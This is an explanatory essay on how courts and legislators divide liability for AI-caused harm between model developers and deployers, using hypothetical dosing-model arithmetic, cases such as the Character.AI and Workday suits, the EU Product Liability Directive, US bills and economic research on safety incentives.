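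Google strongly disagreed with the ruling, saying that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). No jury decided the question. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The 2025 order is therefore one trial judge's view of a set of allegations. It does not bind other courts or address how Google and Character Technologies would have divided the damages.

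### One vendor and hundreds of employers

Workday sells software that many employers use to sort job applications, so its position is like that of the software firm in the dosing example. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent. Employers had allegedly handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates, and federal discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers.

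This theory makes the vendor directly liable without releasing the employers. It also lets applicants bring one case against Workday instead of hundreds against its customers. It would be harder to use against the company that trained the underlying model, because the employers have not handed that company any hiring decisions.

The case began in 2023, but no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people to join the age discrimination claim as a group. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up the age discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify nationwide classes covering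 several kinds of discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions. Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. In their own statements, the applicants describe rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled at least one of these features and from nearly 500 that had not. If those figures are right, fewer than one in five of these employers had enabled a disputed feature.

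A shared supplier therefore makes it easier to find a defendant but does not prove that its customers' products failed in the same way. If B's model gives the wrong dose under its default settings, patients from many clinics can rely on much the same evidence against B. If each software firm has rewritten the instructions and added its own checks, B can argue that every case needs a separate trial. Workday's figures also come only from arguments in its own filings. Workday and its customers, not the applicants, hold most of the records that could show whom its software scored.

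### Contribution, indemnity and contract terms

Suppose one traced patient has lost $100,000. A jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to B and 30 percent to the software firm, and finds that the clinic was careful. If the two companies are jointly and severally liable, whichever pays more than its share can demand that the other repay the excess, which is called contribution.

Indemnity moves the whole loss from one company to another. The law sometimes requires it, as when a shop that innocently sold a faulty product recovers everything it paid from the manufacturer. Companies can also agree to it in a contract. A developer may require its customers to indemnify it against claims over their products, or it may disclaim responsibility for errors and cap what a customer can recover. An injured patient has not signed these contracts, so they affect only how the companies divide the loss, not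 what the patient can claim.

Suppose B's contract caps its liability to the software firm at one year's fees, or $20,000. The table shows what each company ends up paying if both can pay, the patient collects the full $100,000 from the software firm, and the court enforces the contract.

| Contract between B and the software firm | B finally pays | Software firm finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant term | $70,000 | $30,000 |
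| Cap of $20,000 on B's liability to the firm | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Firm indemnifies B | $0 | $100,000 |

The cap would have made no difference if the patient had collected from B instead. B would have paid $100,000, recovered $30,000 from the software firm, and been left with its own $70,000 share. The patient's choice of defendant, which may depend only on which company is easier to find, could cost the software firm $50,000. An indemnity has the same effect whichever company the patient sues, but many courts will not enforce one that covers a company's own carelessness unless the wording is clear.

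Scholars disagree about how far the law should let developers and deployers divide the loss by contract. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, regard the split as mainly a matter for contract law, because both sides are likely to be corporations that can negotiate over it. Gabison and Xian point out that an AI provider cannot anticipate everything its customers will do, and so may not want to accept a risk it cannot measure. They would have the two sides divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable by default.

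The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, takes the opposite view in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill published in July 2026. According to the bill's findings, developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses with little ability to test the model or make it safe. This objection is persuasive for small deployers. A hospital chain that buys millions of queries can bargain over the terms, but a software firm with ten employees will probably have to accept them. Even a fair bargain does not help an injured patient if the firm has promised to cover losses it cannot afford.

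### When the software firm is bankrupt

Now suppose the software firm is bankrupt and can pay nothing. Its promise to indemnify B is worthless, and so is B's right to contribution. The patient bears the firm's $30,000 share of the loss under several liability, while B bears it under joint and several liability.

Some states compromise by making a defendant jointly liable only if its share of the fault exceeds a threshold, often 50 percent. The next table compares the three rules and shows what would happen if the jury had reversed the shares, putting only 30 percent of the fault on B.

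| Rule | B pays if 70% at fault | Patient bears | B pays if 30% at fault | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $70,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Joint liability only above 50% | $100,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $70,000 |

Because of the threshold, a small change in the jury's finding can greatly change what a defendant owes. If the jury sets B's share at 50 percent instead of 51, B owes $50,000 instead of $100,000.

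Courts can also divide the missing share among everyone else at fault, including the victim, an approach Nguyen and colleagues trace through several American statutes. Suppose the patient had ignored a warning and the jury assigned 60 percent of the fault to B, 30 percent to the software firm and 10 percent to the patient. The court would split the firm's $30,000 between B and the patient in a ratio of six to one. B would pay $85,714 in total, and the patient would bear $14,286. If the patient were not at fault, B would bear all the missing share, as it would under joint liability.

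If B was also careless, it seems reasonable to make B cover the $30,000, even though B can fairly object that it has thousands of customers and cannot check the finances of each. B chose to do business with the software firm and earned money from it, while the patient had probably never heard of either company. This reasoning is weaker if B's share of the fault is very small.

The unpaid amounts add up when one firm supplies many clinics. B's model caused 225 of the traced injuries. If the same bankrupt firm had built the assistant in every case and was 30 percent at fault each time, its unpaid shares would total $6.75 million. AI app makers do go bankrupt. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Character.AI filed in October 2026 and that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

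### The European directive

The European Union has gone further than any American state towards settling these questions in one law. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) has been in force since December 2024 and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs earlier products, so a product's release date will matter in the first cases.

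Liability under the directive is strict. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* explains that the rules now cover software, including AI, but that a company's responsibility depends on its place in the supply chain. The software firm is liable as the manufacturer of the finished assistant. B is also liable if its model was a defective component that made the assistant defective, and the firm built the model in or agreed to its inclusion. B has a defence if the defect came from the assistant's design or from the firm's instructions to B. B could use this defence if the firm's code had sent the patient's weight without a unit.

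Under the directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as the manufacturer of the modified version. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model and changes how it handles drug doses might fall under this rule. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, an injured patient can claim against that company but not the original developer.

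The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but the directive offers help with each step:

- A patient who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order a company to disclose evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that its product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
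- If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions would help a traced patient who cannot explain why B's model chose the wrong dose. They would do much less for the 400 untraced patients, because they link a known product to an injury but do not identify whose model was in the product.

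Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so B would have to cover the bankrupt firm's $30,000. A company that pays can seek recovery from the others under national law. No contract can limit what the patient may claim, but the companies have some freedom to agree on how to split the cost. The directive expressly lets a product maker waive its right to recover from the supplier of defective software if that supplier is a micro or small enterprise (roughly, one with fewer than 50 employees). This could protect a start-up that supplies a specialised model. The leading foundation model developers are too large to qualify, and courts may have to decide whether a similar waiver in their favour is still enforceable under national law.

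### American laws and proposals

American legislators have proposed many bills but settled few rules on how to divide the loss. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) warned that even if some of the pending state bills passed, people would still disagree about which companies in the development process had to meet the bills' standards.

Colorado addressed this question in the 2026 law that replaced its AI Act. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the law covers claims under the state's discrimination statutes in which an automated system materially influenced an important decision. Courts must divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to each one's fault. If a rejected job applicant won $100,000 and the software's developer was 60 percent at fault, the developer would owe $60,000 and the employer $40,000. Colorado generally makes each defendant pay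 only its own share, so if one of them went bankrupt, the applicant would probably lose that defendant's share. The rule does not apply to ordinary injuries, such as an overdose.

The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would cover physical injuries. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer would be liable as a developer mainly if it had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit developers' liability to deployers. It has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

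The Future of Life Institute's model bill, a template for state legislatures, would treat the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could escape that status only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model, that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen the alteration, and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning, standing instructions and connections to databases would not count as such an alteration. In the dosing example, B could not avoid liability merely because the software firm had given the model new instructions and linked it to patients' records.

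If the model was defective, every developer, distributor or deployer that contributed to the harm would be jointly and severally liable. A company that paid could seek contribution from the others. The court would weigh each one's part in causing the harm and the defect, its access to information about the model's risks, and how closely its actions were connected to the injury. The bill would void any promise by a deployer to indemnify the developer, as well as terms that limit claims under the Act, which might include the $20,000 cap in the earlier example. Developers would have to keep logs and test results for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

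Two parts of the bill need clearer wording. The bill makes each company jointly liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, and B might argue that this limits B's liability to 70 percent. That reading would defeat the purpose of joint liability, so a legislature should explicitly exclude it. The bill also defines a deployer as any person who uses one of these models, even for their own purposes. Read literally, this definition includes the nurse, who could owe the full $100,000 if their mistake contributed to the overdose. The Institute seems to have businesses in mind, and a legislature could easily exempt employees and ordinary users.

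| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Model developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | In force, for products marketed after December 9, 2026 | Strictly liable for a defective model built into a product | Strictly liable if it made the finished product |
| Colorado's rule | Enacted in 2026, for discrimination claims | Liable according to its relative fault | Liable according to its relative fault |
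| AI LEAD Act | Federal bill, not law | Liable for careless design, poor warnings and dangerous defects | Liable mainly for substantial modification or deliberate misuse |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Template, not law | Manufacturer, jointly liable | Jointly liable if it contributed to the harm |

### How jurors might assign the fault

All the calculations above start from percentages that a jury chose, and jurors may want to blame the AI system itself. A court cannot allow this, because an AI system is not a legal person and has no money. Nguyen and colleagues tested what people do with that blame in an online experiment with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors.

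Each participant read two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the loss of business data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI system could not bear fault and asked them to divide it among the other three. In a final round, participants learned some of the legal rules for calculating damages from fault, then divided the fault again while a calculator showed what each party would owe.

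Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 percent) assigned some of the fault to the AI system in at least one case in the first round, giving 97 such answers in total. When they had to remove the AI system, they gave all of its share to the deployer in only a minority of these answers. In 71 of them (73 percent), they moved some of the fault to the victim, the user or both.

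That figure overstates the problem if the jurors were simply scaling up everyone's share until the total was 100 percent again. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted the answers that gave the victim or user more than this scaling would. They found 26 such answers among the 95 for which they could do the calculation, or 27 percent.

Three participants who began with identical answers about the leaked manuscript show how much the choice matters. Each first put 10 percent of the fault on the victim, 40 percent on the deployer, 35 percent on the user and 15 percent on the AI system. The table applies their second answers to a $100,000 loss, assuming the user cannot pay.

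| What the participant did with the AI system's 15% | Victim / deployer / user | Victim collects under several liability | Victim collects under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the deployer | 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Scaled up every share | 12 / 47 / 41 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Moved blame to the victim and user | 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that careless deployers and users of generative AI should be jointly and severally liable. This protects the victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim.

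They also checked whether jurors would distort their findings to make a company pay. Participants who learned of a rule with a sharp threshold changed their answers to cross it in only 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only of rules without thresholds. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, but together they raised the share of findings favouring the victim by 3.9 percentage points. A shift of that size could matter in a close case, where one percentage point decides whether B owes half the loss or all of it.

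The evidence that blame moves to victims and users is weaker. Every participant had to remove the AI system in the second round, so no comparison group answered the same question twice, and some people may have changed their minds for other reasons. In two of the cases, the researchers wrote the facts so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm, so participants who did not blame it were not necessarily making a mistake. The participants also worked alone from short written descriptions, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and argue with one another before they decide.

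The experiment also treated the deployer and the model's developer as a single company, so its results don't show whether a jury would blame a model's mistake on B, which trained the model, or on the software firm, which put its name on the product. A judge could reduce the confusion by telling jurors, before they divide the fault, that the AI system is not a party, and by asking them separately what B and the software firm each did wrong.

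## How each rule changes developers' spending on safety

Developers decide how much to spend on safety before anyone is injured, so the damages they expect to pay can affect how carefully they test. In the dosing example, developer B's model causes $37.5 million of the $100 million in harm. Suppose B could halve its model's rate of dangerous doses by spending $12 million on testing and retraining. This would prevent $18.75 million of harm, which is more than it would cost. But under some rules B would lose money by doing this, because most of the savings would go to other developers.

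To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that all four developers can pay what they owe, every patient sues, B cares only about money, and the other three leave their models as they are. It also assumes, for now, that B must pay even if it took care.

### How much of the savings B keeps

If investigators trace every injury, B pays for exactly the harm its own model causes. The improvement cuts B's bill from $37.5 million to $18.75 million. B keeps all the savings, so it makes the investment.

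If a court divides every loss, traced or not, by share of queries, B pays 30 percent of the total, whichever models caused the losses. The improvement reduces the total from $100 million to $81.25 million and B's bill from $30 million to about $24.4 million. B saves $5.63 million, less than half of what it would have to spend. A saves $7.5 million, C $3.75 million and D $1.88 million, although none of them contributed to the improvement.

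In general, if a developer with market share *s* prevents harm worth *H*, its own liability falls by only *sH*. Economists call this the dilution of liability.

Courts have not gone that far. They use market shares only for plaintiffs who cannot identify the maker. In the dosing example, investigators can trace 60 percent of the injuries, and B keeps all the savings on those. On the other 40 percent, B keeps none of the savings if the patients recover nothing, and 30 percent of the savings if the court uses plain market shares.

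| Rule | B saves | Does B spend the $12 million? |
|---|---|---|
| All injuries traced | $18.75 million | Yes |
| Accurate risk-weighted shares for untraced injuries | $18.75 million | Yes |
| Plain shares for untraced injuries | $13.5 million | Yes |
| Untraced patients recover nothing | $11.25 million | No |
| Plain shares for every injury | $5.63 million | No |

Market-share liability therefore improves B's incentives if it covers only the injuries that investigators cannot trace, and weakens them if it replaces tracing. If *t* is the fraction of injuries that investigators can trace, B keeps *t* of its savings under the ordinary rules and *t* + (1 − *t*)*s* when plain shares govern the rest. Under the ordinary rules, B would invest only if at least about 64 percent of injuries were traceable. Using plain shares for the rest lowers that threshold to 49 percent.

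Alternative liability has a similar effect. If the four developers ended up splitting the untraced losses equally, B would keep a quarter of what it saved by reducing those losses. It would keep $13.13 million overall, so it would still invest.

The next table shows what each developer would save by halving its own failure rate.

| Developer | Harm prevented | Saves if untraced patients recover nothing | Saves if plain shares govern untraced injuries | Saves if plain shares govern every injury |
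|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12.5 million | $7.5 million | $9.5 million | $5 million |
| B | $18.75 million | $11.25 million | $13.5 million | $5.63 million |
| C | $6.25 million | $3.75 million | $4.25 million | $1.25 million |
| D | $12.5 million | $7.5 million | $8 million | $1.25 million |

A and D could prevent the same amount of harm. But dividing liability for the untraced injuries by plain market share adds $2 million to A's incentive to do so and only $500,000 to D's, because D has a small share of the market. D therefore gains the least incentive of any developer, even though its model is the most dangerous.

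Critics of market-share liability have often used the example of blood-clotting proteins that carried HIV. A company that screened its donors and heated its product to kill the virus would owe as much as a careless company with the same sales. This is a good objection to dividing liability by market share alone, but a weaker argument for dismissing the claims, because then neither company pays for the untraced infections and the careful one still gets no reward.

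Mungan (2024), in *Market Share Liability versus (Random) Strict Liability*, compares market-share liability with ordinary strict liability, under which the plaintiff must prove who caused the harm. Ordinary strict liability gives a company at least as much reason to take care as market-share liability does, if the company's chance of having to pay for harm it caused is at least as large as its market share. B meets that condition because it has a 60 percent chance of being identified and a 30 percent market share. But Mungan applies market shares to every injury, so the comparison is not evidence against using them only for the 400 untraced patients.

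### When a small change in the odds decides everything

Shavell (1985) used a theoretical model in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* to examine a further problem with the ordinary rules. If courts impose liability only when the probability of causation passes a threshold such as 50 percent, a company whose probability is always lower has too little reason to reduce the risk. B's probability is 37.5 percent in each untraced case, so it pays for none of them.

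A threshold can also make the reward for safety too large. Suppose A and C have kept complete records, so that only B's and D's injuries remain untraced. B's model caused 150 of these 250 injuries, or 60 percent. If the court accepts statistics as proof, B owes all $25 million, though its model caused only $15 million of the harm. If B halves its failure rate, its model causes 75 of the remaining 175 injuries, or 43 percent, and B owes nothing. B saves $25 million by preventing $7.5 million of untraced harm. D's share rises to 57 percent, so D owes $17.5 million even though its model has not changed.

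Liability in proportion to each developer's probability of having caused the harm avoids both errors, as do accurate risk-weighted shares. When B improves its model, its share of the risk falls from 37.5 percent to about 23 percent, and the untraced loss falls from $40 million to $32.5 million. B's bill for untraced injuries therefore falls from $15 million to $7.5 million, a reduction equal to the harm it prevented.

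This works only if the court measures the failure rate of the improved model. If the court kept using B's old share of 37.5 percent, B would save $2.81 million on the untraced injuries instead of $7.5 million. B would still invest, since its total savings would be $14.06 million, but it might not if fewer injuries were traceable.

Developers could also try to improve their test results without making their models safer. If B trained its model on the expert's questions, its measured failure rate might halve even though the model failed just as often in clinics. B's share of the $40 million would then fall from $15 million to $9.23 million, and its competitors would pay the $5.77 million difference. The expert should therefore keep the questions secret.

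### When careful developers owe nothing

The examples so far assume that B pays whether or not it was careful. But most American claims against a developer would require proof of fault, and the courts that adopted market-share liability for DES kept that requirement. Suppose a court decides that reasonable care includes the $12 million of testing, because the testing costs less than the harm it prevents. Once B has done the testing, it owes nothing, even though its model still causes $18.75 million of harm.

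B would have a much stronger reason to test if plain shares applied to every injury and a careless B had to pay its full share. Testing would then save B $30 million instead of $5.63 million. Even if untraced patients recovered nothing, testing would save the $22.5 million that B would otherwise owe traced patients.

However, a patient must prove that the missing test would have prevented the injury. The original dosing example assumed that careful testing would have prevented every injury, but this testing would prevent only half of them. The chance that it would have saved any particular patient is therefore exactly 50 percent. A strict court could dismiss every claim, which would leave B with no reason to test. A court that followed Judge Calabresi's reasoning in *Zuchowicz* could let all the traced patients recover damages. A court could also make B pay only for the half of the harm that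 testing would have prevented. B would then owe the traced patients $11.25 million, slightly less than the testing costs.

B's incentives also depend on what the other developers do. Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz developed the standard economic analysis of harm with several wrongdoers. Their *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998) explains that a negligence rule with joint and several liability leads every company to take the right amount of care if courts set the standard correctly and everyone can pay. Under several liability, a careless company may pay only part of the extra damage it causes, because the court attributes the rest to careful companies that owe nothing.

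*The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (Guttel and Leshem, 2014) illustrates the joint rule with an injury that costs $100. Each of two companies can take a precaution for $20. If neither does, a court would charge the first company 90 percent of the loss and the second 10 percent. The first company takes care because $20 is less than $90. If the second did not, it would be the only careless company and would owe the full $100, so it takes care too. If its share were capped at 10 percent, it would risk owing $10 rather than spend $20.

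Those models assume that both companies had some part in the harm. When only one unknown foundation model caused it, a careful competitor can protect a careless one even more completely. If C alone has tested properly, the untraced patients may lose against all four developers, and C's spending would then free its competitors from $35 million of liability.

A negligence rule also gives developers little reason to do more than courts demand. If the industry's usual test costs $3 million and prevents a fifth of B's harm, a jury might consider that test sufficient. B would then have no legal reason to spend the other $9 million, even though that spending would prevent another $11.25 million of harm.

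### Injuries that need two failures

Accurate shares give B the right incentives in the dosing example because each model's injuries simply add to the total. They work less well when one company's carelessness makes another's more harmful.

Kornhauser and Revesz use the example of two companies that dump waste at the same landfill, where each extra ton does more damage than the last. Suppose the damage in thousands of dollars is the square of the total number of tons. If each company dumps 10 tons, the damage is $400,000, and each pays $200,000. If one company dumps an 11th ton, the damage rises by $41,000. That company now pays 11/21 of the total, or $231,000, so its bill rises by only $31,000. The other company pays the remaining $10,000 of the increase. Dumping is therefore too cheap, even though the shares accurately reflect who dumped what. Something similar could happen with AI if a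 sudden wave of overdoses filled the hospitals that treat them, so that each additional overdose did more harm than the one before.

A court could instead charge each company for the harm its own waste added. If each company dumps 10 tons, the total harm is $400,000. One company's waste alone would have done $100,000 of damage, so each company would pay $300,000, for a total of $600,000. Kornhauser and Revesz mention a rule of this kind that gives companies the right incentives but collects more than the plaintiff lost.

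Guttel and Leshem study a product with two parts from different manufacturers, much like a clinic's dosing assistant backed up by a pharmacy's checker. The product injures someone only if both parts are defective. Each manufacturer can cut the chance of a defect in its part from two-thirds to one-third for $16, and an injury costs $90. The expected harm is $40 if neither takes care and $20 if one does, so having one take care is worth the $16.

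Neither manufacturer will take care if they split the loss in proportion to their chances of a defect. When both are careless, each expects to pay $20. If one takes care, its expected share of the damages falls to $6.67, but it also spends $16 on precautions, for a total of $22.67. The other manufacturer's expected share falls to $13.33, so it gains from precautions it did not pay for.

Proportional shares can have the opposite effect if a defect in either part is enough to cause the injury. With the same figures, the expected harm is $80 when neither manufacturer takes care and $50 when both do. The $30 reduction is less than the $32 they would spend. Each manufacturer will still take care, because doing so also shifts part of its share onto the other.

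These examples assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, how companies divide the loss matters much less, because each can avoid liability by taking care. A legislature that wants strict liability for AI therefore has to be more careful about how it divides the damages.

### How much each developer sells

Damages also affect how much each developer sells. Suppose clinics send 1 percent more dosing queries, and all the extra queries go to D's model. This adds $2.5 million of harm, but if plain shares apply to every injury, D's bill rises by about $1.16 million. If the extra queries went to A's model instead, they would add $625,000 of harm, but A's bill would rise by about $850,000. Plain shares therefore make growth too expensive for the safer developer and too cheap for the more dangerous one.

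Economists have usually studied how these rules affect the industry as a whole. In Mungan's model, companies choose both how safe to make their products and how many to produce. Market-share liability reduces production more than ordinary strict liability does, because it ties each company's damages to its output. Whether lower production is harmful depends on the product. Selling less DES to pregnant women would clearly have been beneficial, but fewer AI dosing assistants might leave some patients worse off.

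Mungan finds that courts could do better by picking one company from the market at random and making it pay, unless the industry is already producing too much. A company's chance of being picked would not grow with its sales, so the rule would discourage production less. Courts seem very unlikely to accept this, because a plaintiff's right to sue would depend on a random draw unrelated to the defendant's conduct.

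Charreire and Langlais (2017) find that dividing damages by market share leads to lower output than dividing them equally, and that neither rule produces the best combination of output and care. An equal split also makes companies' market shares more unequal when some have lower costs than others. In the dosing example, an equal split would charge D a quarter of the untraced losses, although D handles only a tenth of the queries. That matches the risk D creates, but a small developer with a safe model would pay the same amount.

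### Free-riding and common standards

When plain shares govern every injury, each developer would like the others to spend more on safety. If B spent $12 million on safety, its three competitors would save $13.13 million between them, and they would rather have the savings without helping to pay. Insurers might make this worse, because an insurer has less reason to offer B a discount for a safer model if B's damages depend mostly on the industry's total.

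But the developers could also bargain over the savings. B would lose about $6.4 million if it paid for the improvement alone, which is less than half of what the other three would gain. They could cover B's loss and all come out ahead. Such a bargain is easier among four developers than among 300 drug companies, although each of the three would still be tempted to let the other two pay.

A common testing standard may be more practical than payments to a competitor. Under plain shares, A saves 40 cents for every dollar of harm that B, C or D prevents, so a large developer has good reason to press the others to adopt a standard. They might jointly pay for a large set of dosing questions and agree not to sell a medical version of any model that fails. Competition law would limit what they could agree on, since developers that discuss release dates could also delay a cheaper competitor. A shared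 test can also miss the same problem in every model. If it contains no questions about children, all four models may pass it and then give the wrong dose for children.

Accurate risk-weighting removes most of developers' incentive to police one another, because developer A no longer gains when developer B's model improves. A legislature that adopts it cannot count on such policing and may have to require testing directly.

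### What happened when implant suppliers faced lawsuits

The DES cases cannot show whether market-share liability makes companies more careful, because the FDA banned the drug's use in pregnancy nine years before *Sindell*. No study seems to have measured how liability affects AI developers' spending on safety. The best evidence about suppliers in a similar position comes from the medical implant industry after patients sued DuPont over Vitek's failed jaw implants.

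Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, examined American medical device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. They used the patents' text to identify categories consisting largely of implants, then compared the number of patents in those categories with the number for other medical devices, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy in 1990. In this difference-in-differences design, a gap that opens after 1990 is the effect of suppliers' new fear of lawsuits, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

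After 1990, patents on implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo left out jaw implants and silicone breast implants, the two products at the centre of the lawsuits, so the fall reflects damage to the rest of the industry. The decline began immediately and grew as more suppliers stopped selling to implant makers.

They also compared American companies with foreign ones to check whether patients had lost confidence in implants. That would have hurt both groups, but foreign companies could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. Implant patents by American companies fell significantly relative to those by foreign companies, which points to the loss of supplies. Device approvals showed a similar decline. Implant patents began to recover about four or five years after Congress protected the suppliers in 1998.

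Galasso and Luo found no fall in the suppliers' own patents on the polymers used in implants, even at DuPont. Implants were a small part of these companies' business, so the cheapest response was to stop supplying polymers for them.

A foundation model developer could make the same choice. Suppose B earns $20 million from clinics. If investigators could trace every injury, B would pay $37.5 million in damages without the improvement, or $30.75 million with it ($18.75 million in damages plus $12 million in costs). B loses money either way, so it may forbid medical use instead of making its model safer. Whether patients benefit then depends on what the clinics do. The queries B now handles cause $37.5 million of harm. That would fall to $18.75 million if the clinics switched to A's model, but rise to $75 million if they switched to D's.

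Galasso and Luo say this could happen in AI and robotics, because large companies supply general technology to many small ones, the harm is hard to predict, and the small companies may go bankrupt when it occurs. The comparison with DuPont is limited because B has more power than DuPont did to make its customers' products safer. A software firm that loses access to B's model can also switch to an open-weight model, whereas implant makers struggled to find other materials.

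The study also counts patents rather than injuries, and some of the missing inventions might have harmed people. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the benefit of fewer product failures.

Other research links greater liability to more innovation. Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more of their revenue on research. Galasso and Luo's own earlier work found that medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. One explanation is that the threat of lawsuits makes doctors want safer equipment.

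Galasso and Luo's later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, examines lawsuits against the device makers themselves. It found that companies introduced fewer new products after being sued over a type of device, and so did other companies that made the same type. The decline did not spread to other types, and patenting did not slow. The lawsuits also appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices. Of these studies, this one is closest to B's decision, and it suggests that liability can improve safety when the company that pays can also fix the product.

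Moving liability up the supply chain can also change how customers behave. Galasso and Luo cite an argument by Helland and colleagues about drug companies that charge the same price in every state. If one small state shifts liability from doctors to the manufacturer, the price there hardly changes, but doctors may prescribe the drug more because they face less liability. If a state shifted all the liability for overdoses from clinics to B, clinics might likewise use the assistant more and check its answers less.

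### Strict liability or negligence

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about which basic rule would make developers more careful. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law does too little because it requires plaintiffs to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, and proposes changing both.

Part of Weil's case for strict liability rests on the distinction between how carefully a company acts and how much it does. As *Strict Liability versus Negligence* explains, a driver who must pay for every accident has a reason to drive less as well as more carefully. Under a negligence rule, a careful driver does not pay for the extra danger of a needless trip. Similarly, once B has done the testing, it owes nothing under a negligence rule, so it has no reason to count the remaining $18.75 million of harm when deciding how widely to sell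 its model. Under strict liability, it would count all of the traced harm.

According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that some dangers come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, so a court could not name any reasonable precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model may itself be careless. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

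Ramakrishnan is probably right about a model that encourages a child's suicide, because few juries would accept that nobody could have foreseen it. Weil's argument is stronger for smaller risks. A jury can decide whether B should have run a standard test, but it would struggle to decide whether B should have spent another $5 million on an unproven method that might prevent $8 million of harm. Under strict liability, B would have a reason to try the method even if nobody told it to, at least if most of the injuries it caused could be traced to it.

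Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it ignores benefits the developer cannot charge for. Suppose B earns $10 million from its model after the testing, and the model prevents $30 million of harm to people who never pay for it. Strict liability for the remaining $18.75 million of injuries would lead B to withdraw a useful product, whereas a negligence rule would let B keep offering it. The objection is serious for an open-weight model that helps strangers defend their computers against attack. It matters less for a dosing assistant, because clinics can pay for most of the benefits to their own patients.

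The two also differ on whether existing law already allows strict liability. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development with blasting and keeping a tiger, activities for which people must pay for the harm they cause even when they are careful. American courts treat an activity as abnormally dangerous only if it is uncommon and remains highly risky despite reasonable care. Weil thinks frontier AI development is clearly uncommon, because so few companies have the computing power to train these models. Ramakrishnan expects that argument to become harder to maintain as powerful models spread. A dosing assistant would be a difficult case regardless, since clinics use many products that sometimes injure patients.

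Under either rule, developers have a reason not to look for dangers in their own models, because plaintiffs can use the findings against them. Under strict liability, plaintiffs would not need to prove carelessness, but evidence of it could still lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability might discourage research even more, because proof that the model caused the harm would be enough for the plaintiff to win. But B would have to pay for injuries traced to its model whether or not it had studied them, so it would gain from finding a flaw early. Which effect is larger depends on whether plaintiffs could prove causation without B's research.

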